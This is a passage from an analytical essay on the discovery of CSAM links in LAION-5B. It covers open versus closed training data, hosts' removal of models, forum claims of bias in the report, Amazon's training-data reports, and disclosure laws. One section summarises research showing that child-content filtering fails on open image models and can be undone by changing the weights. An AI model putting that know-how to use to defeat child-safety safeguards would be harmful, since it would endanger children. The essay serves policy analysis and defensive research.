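Copies of the model returned after Runway withdrew it, but Hugging Face never announced that it would refuse the model, so hosts may still be able to block it. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn had suggested to AP that companies fingerprint misused models, as they do abuse images, so that hosts could recognize another upload. This would work well for unaltered copies but poorly for the thousands of altered ones.

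Hosts act on specific reports, though not always completely. After Thorn told Hugging Face about what appeared to be a remaining copy of LAION-5B, Hugging Face disabled access after going through its moderation process. When the publication Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of models for making sexual images of real people without their consent, it removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

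### The argument for keeping data open

LAION argued in August 2024 that an open dataset is safer because anyone can inspect it and help correct it. It also argued that science needs such data, because a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does must be able to retrain it, perhaps with changes, which is impossible if a company keeps the data secret. LAION pointed out that even most open models do not solve this problem, because developers such as Meta and Mistral release the weights without the training data.

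Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* counted hundreds of academic projects that had used LAION-5B and 1,331 citations of the paper that introduced it. The makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney also used the dataset, despite LAION's advice to use it only for research.

Thiel's study depended on open data and is the best evidence for the argument that openness allows inspection. But openness alone was not enough, because he also needed Microsoft's matching service and C3P's legal authority, and his report came sixteen months after the first complaint. Inspection also doesn't require letting everyone download everything. LAION accepted this in practice when it put Re-LAION-5B behind a form that asks for users' affiliation and their consent to research use.

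Reproducibility is a weaker argument for a list of links than for a stored collection of pictures. Because so many links have died, a team that downloads the images today can't train on exactly the set that Stability AI or Runway used in 2022, and LAION's fingerprints can't be used to recover missing pictures. Compared with the dead links, cleaning removed little of the dataset. The lighter version of Re-LAION-5B lacks about 1.1% of the original entries, and the stricter one about 3%.

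Taking the data offline for eight months did more harm, though not to companies that had finished training. Independent auditors lost access to the material they studied unless they had their own copies, and LAION had urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. Abeba Birhane, who had helped to audit LAION's data in 2021, is one researcher who needs such access. By the summer of 2024 she was a senior adviser at the Mozilla Foundation. ABC News' *AI industry is influencing the world* reported that her newest research linked larger collections of online training data to more racist outputs, especially against Black men. Such research is hard to do on a dataset that nobody outside a company can see.

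### Would cleaner training data make models safe?

Both sides have tended to assume that better data would make models safer. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger measure than LAION's. They removed all pictures of children they could find, not only abuse images, because a model can combine ordinary pictures of children with adult sexual content.

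The researchers used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse images, which they did not try to generate for legal and ethical reasons. They tested whether a model trained without pictures of children could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. First they compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures. The best method found 94% of the children, which would leave millions undetected in a dataset of billions of pictures. Then they trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets, and human raters judged whether the resulting images showed a child in glasses and how old the child looked.

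They measured safety by the smallest number of requests that gives a user a chosen chance of at least one success. If each request succeeds independently with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. A larger number means a safer model.

Filtering helped only a little. A user needed at most 12 requests to get the picture with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. When the researchers altered the filtered model's weights, as anyone can with an open model, getting the picture took about as many requests as with an unfiltered model, and the age difference fell to two years. They showed that such changes can work even when the filter has missed nothing. Filtering also made the models worse at generating images of harmless subjects, such as playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues concluded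 that current filters give closed models limited protection and open models none.

A child in glasses is an imperfect substitute. Glasses are common in ordinary photographs, and a model might combine children with sexual content more or less easily than with glasses. The training sets were also much smaller than LAION-5B. But these details probably don't much affect the result for open models, because a person who can alter a model can train it on what its makers left out.

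Supporters of restriction can reasonably conclude that no amount of cleaning makes an open image model safe to release, so hosts must control the models themselves. The owner of a closed model can also screen requests and finished pictures, as Thiel noted to Hendrix. Supporters of openness can use the same result to argue that misuse did not depend on the abuse images in LAION-5B, and that restricting datasets would do little to stop it. The result is also a problem for Harris and Willner's proposal to let a model return once its makers had rebuilt it without CSAM, because a rebuilt open model could be just as easy to misuse. Thorn similarly conceded that careful work by the makers of version 1.5 would have had limited impact unless the hobbyists who trained it further had been equally careful.

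Hash matching is still worth doing for the victims, even if the resulting model is no safer. Creţu and colleagues tested whether filtering stops models from generating new images, whereas matching keeps existing images out of a dataset and away from people who download it.

The findings therefore justify checking every large dataset before release, and they justified taking the original LAION-5B offline. They don't justify a general ban on open datasets, because a cleaned version with restricted access addresses most of the objection and hinders research little. The findings only weakly support withdrawing models. The separate evidence of misuse is much stronger, and because of it mainstream hosts should stop offering version 1.5 without safeguards. This would have a modest benefit, mainly by making the model less convenient for casual users.

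404 Media reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy models in five cases involving improperly obtained data, including a settlement with Amazon over children's voice recordings. But such an order binds a company that controls its own model, and it would not remove copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from private computers.

Law could do more about future datasets. Gupta proposed strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for anyone who releases web-scale data without vetting it. The effect would depend largely on what counts as vetting. If publishers could comply by matching their links against child safety organizations' lists, they would have a reason to run the check that LAION omitted in 2022. If a single missed picture were enough for liability, few nonprofits would risk publishing such data, because no list is complete.

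Small developers would also need help, since many cannot access the matching tools. Thorn suggested that larger institutions release datasets they have checked, after an outside audit, so that hobbyists could train on those.

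## Did the report serve companies with closed models?

Open projects bore nearly all the consequences of Thiel's report. LAION kept its data offline for eight months and Runway later withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, while no company with a closed model seems to have withdrawn anything because of the finding. Some supporters of open AI suspected that somebody had intended this outcome.

### The charge

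The accusation appeared in forum threads started on 20 December 2023, the day the report came out. The comments are pseudonymous, so there is no way to tell who wrote them or what they knew. No named researcher, company or campaign group seems to have made the same charge in public.

The fullest argument that the report served companies with closed models came from a commenter who said that companies selling AI keep their training data secret, so nobody can find anything wrong with it and only free and open projects get into trouble. The commenter added that PhotoDNA, the matching tool Thiel used, belongs to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Developers who stop scraping the web may also have to buy checked or licensed pictures from large corporations. The commenter thought Getty Images, which licenses photographs and was suing Stability AI, stood to gain. Someone else wondered whether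 a lobbying organization was behind the study.

LAION's supporters had reason to be sensitive about this question. O'Brien and Hadero reported that LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, had told AP earlier in 2023 that he wanted the data to be public partly so that a handful of powerful companies would not control AI.

The comments claim both that somebody arranged or slanted the study to help companies with closed models and that it did help them. The study could have helped them without anyone intending it.

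### Motive and money

The study does not appear to have been commissioned. It began with a tip from Alex Champandard that produced no matches, and a lobby that wanted a scandal would probably have brought better material.

The forum commenter also assumed that Microsoft had donated PhotoDNA for this study. Thiel told Hendrix that the Observatory already had access and ran all the social media images it collected through the service to avoid storing illegal ones. He also described looking for ways around the default limit on requests per second, which doesn't suggest special help from Microsoft. The result didn't depend on Microsoft alone, since C3P checked the matches and LAION later found others with C3P's fingerprints.

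The Observatory's documented money came from foundations and the US government, and none of these funders sells AI models. Craig Newmark Philanthropies' *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time* (2019) announced a $5 million gift from the foundation of Craigslist's founder. Hewlett Foundation's *Stanford University* (2022) records a one-year, $350,000 grant for general support. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative think tank, lists $748,437 from the National Science Foundation in 2021, part of a five-year grant for research on online misinformation.

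It is still unclear who paid for this study. The Hewlett grant had probably run out by the time Thiel started work, and the science foundation's grant was for a different subject. The entry in Stanford's repository lists Thiel as the author and Jeffrey Hancock as head of the research team, but no funder.

The study's partners had closer ties to industry. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) takes money from the US government and companies, and by January 2026 Amazon was funding it and held a seat on its board. Thorn, which also helped Thiel, provides detection tools to companies including Amazon. But there is no sign that either organization chose LAION as the target. NCMEC also severely criticized Amazon in public in 2026, which one would not expect if the company's funding had made NCMEC loyal to it.

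If Thiel's work history suggests any bias, it is toward companies with open models. He used to work for Facebook and Instagram, whose parent company, Meta, was giving away the weights of its Llama language models in 2023.

Some of the suspicion came from misreading. One commenter thought the researcher had revealed a motive in the 404 Media story by calling AI training data "stolen" and saying that LAION-5B should not exist. It was Lloyd Richardson of C3P who said that things "were blindly stolen" and that the whole thing should never have happened. The commenter was not far wrong about Thiel's view of LAION-5B, since Thiel had called for hosts to drop the datasets. But Richardson was objecting to scraping in general, which closed companies do too, and the fingerprint matches did not depend on anyone's opinion of scraping.

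The same commenter suspected bad faith because the report said that possessing LAION-5B meant possessing illegal images, but Thiel had written this only about a populated dataset. The 404 Media story opens with a note that The Capitol Forum, a news and analysis company, supported its publication. That support was for the article and not for Stanford's study, though a hasty reader could confuse the two.

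The claim that Thiel had a hostile motive is based on who might benefit from the report, and there is no good evidence for it. LAION had more reason than anyone to suspect such a motive, but in August 2024 it wrote that it appreciated Thiel's effort "very much."

### Why outsiders could not check OpenAI

The claim that the report had the effect of serving companies with closed models is much stronger. *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023) reported that the Observatory had scanned only LAION's data and that other public databases might have the same problem. Private ones might too, but Thiel could not scan them.

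OpenAI's statement to AP that it did not use LAION data shows how a closed company could benefit from the report. The statement may well be true, but it leaves open the more important question of whether OpenAI had trained on abuse images from any source. Any company collecting pictures from the public web could have picked up the same files that LAION linked to.

To check whether OpenAI's training data included abuse images, an outsider would need the pictures, or at least their web addresses or digital fingerprints, none of which OpenAI publishes. Testing the finished model would not be a substitute, because it would mean trying to produce abuse images, which is illegal, and a refusal would show only that the safeguards had worked.

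OpenAI has since given reason to doubt that its data was free of abuse images. In January 2026 it told Bloomberg that scans of its training data had found potential abuse images, which it reported to NCMEC. This doesn't show what was in the data for the image generator it was selling in 2023, but it does show that avoiding LAION is not enough to avoid such material.

Outsiders can also have trouble establishing simpler facts about a closed model. In 2023, Google denied that its image generator, Imagen, had ever used LAION-5B. Yet *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, published eighteen months later, lists Imagen among the models whose makers disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. Google is probably right about its own model, but outsiders have no training record to check.

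Having a closed model did not protect every company. The finding affected Midjourney, a closed commercial service, because people knew it had used LAION's data. The companies that escaped were those that had disclosed the least about their training data. The forum complaint that only nonprofit projects came under attack was wrong, since Stability AI and Runway, the companies behind Stable Diffusion, are also businesses.

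### Thiel's reply

In their interview, Hendrix told Thiel that people could examine LAION's data because it was open, but could not examine the data behind ChatGPT. Thiel replied that he had expected people to respond to his report with "this is the problem with these open-source models." He agreed that he could do the analysis only because the developers had been transparent about their training material. He did not want open models banned. He suspected that other generative models had the same problem "to varying degrees."

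Thiel wanted more disclosure from everyone. He said the training data of closed models "should be publicly auditable," for reasons that went beyond child safety, and that researchers should be able to repeat his kind of study on it. The published transcript is garbled at this point, so it is unclear whether he wanted companies to release the data or only to let auditors examine it. According to *AI data transparency* (2024), his report had already described how poor disclosure makes it hard to find out which other models used LAION-5B and how they used it.

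Thiel conceded that closed models, whose owners can screen requests and results, are easier to patch than "just handing out a raw model to the world." He was right, and this matters for preventing misuse. But filtering a model's output doesn't remove abuse images from its training data, and it makes them harder for outsiders to notice.

Thiel's reply is convincing about his motive, since someone working for closed companies would be unlikely to ask for public audits of their data. It is less convincing about the report's effect, because his proposals for open projects were much easier to carry out than those for closed ones. A host can remove an open dataset in an afternoon, but auditing closed data requires a law or the owner's consent, and Thiel had neither in December 2023.

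Another of his opinions could have helped the largest closed developers, though he didn't present it that way. He told Hendrix that European lawmakers were paying too much attention to a model's size and the computing power behind it, when harm depends on what the model can do. Generating explicit pictures with Stable Diffusion, for example, takes very little computing power. His point about child safety is sensible, but regulators who followed it would spend more time on small open image models and less on the biggest closed ones.

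### Did developers become more secretive?

Two years before Thiel's report, Abeba Birhane and her coauthors audited LAION-400M in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). They criticized the dataset heavily but credited LAION with releasing it openly when other datasets of that size were "hidden away" inside large institutions. They warned that closing a dataset after an audit is "often a step backwards" because it does little about the underlying problems, and researchers had kept using earlier datasets hundreds of times after the datasets' makers retracted them. They urged large institutions to open their private data to outside audits, and thought the likely harms of such data outweighed any competitive advantage.

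Her later work suggests that closed datasets could be worse than LAION's. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), also written with colleagues, compared LAION-400M with the two-billion-entry English part of LAION-5B and found that hateful content got worse as the dataset grew. If companies collect even more from the same web and filter it no better, their data should be worse still. They may filter it much better, but Birhane could not test that without access to their data.

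Gupta was more certain, writing in January 2024 that companies and academics were assembling datasets larger than LAION-5B that "almost certainly contain CSAM." That was a reasonable guess about any large scrape that nobody had checked against known CSAM, given how common such images are on ordinary websites.

Developers of image generators have become vaguer about their data since Thiel's report. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that the makers of early versions of Stable Diffusion named LAION, while Stability AI described the data for a 2024 version only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data." The paper suggests that greater scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may be the reason.

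Thiel's report probably contributed to the trend toward secrecy, but it can't have started it. *Into the LAIONs Den* came out a month earlier and already called it regrettable that more and more organizations were refusing access to their data and models. Days after publishing his report, Thiel told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training. Artists and Getty were also suing over copyright, which gives companies a strong financial reason not to list what they copied.

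Copyright also explains much of the move to licensed pictures, which the forum commenter expected to enrich large companies. Thiel told Jones that this shift was under way because people had realized that crawling the whole web was "fraught for a number of reasons." Licenses do favor companies that can afford them, but news publishers had been signing deals with AI companies before Thiel's report appeared.

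### Amazon's training data

The best evidence about closed data came out in January 2026. Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of pieces of suspected child sex abuse material from its AI training data in 2025 and removed them before training, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports that year, up from 67,000 in 2024, and "the vast majority" came from Amazon, according to the full Bloomberg story, which The Star ran as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

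These figures are not directly comparable with Thiel's 1,008 validated entries. Amazon found the material by hash matching, but it set its system to accept loose matches, which it said "yields a high percentage of false positives." No outside body confirmed the matches, so the true number of abuse images could be far below the number of reports. The amount of data Amazon scanned is also not public.

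Amazon said it had obtained the data from outside sources, including the public web, and had no details about its origin that would help investigators. It told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, told Bloomberg that nothing could be done with the reports. Thiel's reports had included web addresses, which made removal possible, and this may be the most important difference between the two cases for the children in the pictures.

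The lack of detail also misled the public for six months, as Riana Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and presented them as a flood of AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied such reports, could not work out what Amazon's figure meant until Bloomberg published its story. None of Amazon's reports was about AI-generated material. NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for several reasons, and NCMEC told her that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its fingerprint.

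Bloomberg asked other companies about their data too. Google, like OpenAI, had found and reported potential abuse images. Meta said it searched its data but did not comment on whether it had found any. Anthropic also searched, and said it had not reported any such material from its training data. McNulty said the other companies' AI-related reports came in very small numbers and with enough detail to act on. (She presumably meant reports about training data, because OpenAI alone filed about 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025.)

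Thiel, who had left the Observatory by then, responded much as he had in 2023. He told Bloomberg there should be more transparency about how companies gather, analyze and train on their data. He said collecting data quickly was "a much higher priority than doing safety analyses" and that some errors always remain after filtering.

Amazon did better than LAION in one important respect, because it checked its data against known abuse images before using it. Companies have generally become more careful. A data scientist at Thorn told Bloomberg that many more companies had asked for help cleaning datasets over the previous year, including "some of the biggest players." Thiel's report may have encouraged this, which would mean it burdened closed companies too, though nobody has shown the connection.

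LAION's critics could examine its data and argue about the count, but what the public knows about Amazon's data comes from Amazon, NCMEC and two reporters. US law gives companies little reason to volunteer more. They must report abuse images they become aware of but, as NCMEC told 404 Media, have no duty to look for them. Companies that search thoroughly and report what they find therefore risk headlines like Amazon's, which gives them a reason not to search.

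### Disclosure rules

New laws require companies to disclose some information about their training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Using the European Commission's template, they name large public datasets and the web domains they scraped most, and describe how they removed illegal content. Regulators can ask for further information in confidence. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a general description of their datasets, including where the data came from and whether they bought or licensed it.

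The disclosures required by either law would not be enough to repeat Thiel's study, because developers don't have to publish individual web addresses or fingerprints. The disclosures can also contain very little detail. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted one from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which said it had used "publicly available content obtained from the open internet" and some datasets from third parties. That description would also fit LAION-5B. The company's model has open weights, so users can download it, but they can't tell from the disclosure what specific data it was trained on.

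Gupta proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to check training data without publishing it. In such a proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer could prove to an auditor that a model was trained on a particular dataset and that the dataset contained no known abuse images. Gupta called the method a promising start. Generating the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

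As a simpler check, developers could send fingerprints of their training images to C3P or NCMEC, which could compare them with their own lists and publish the number of matches. The organization doing the check would not see the images, but it would have to trust the developer to send a complete set of fingerprints. A regulator with the power to inspect the company's records could verify that the set was complete.
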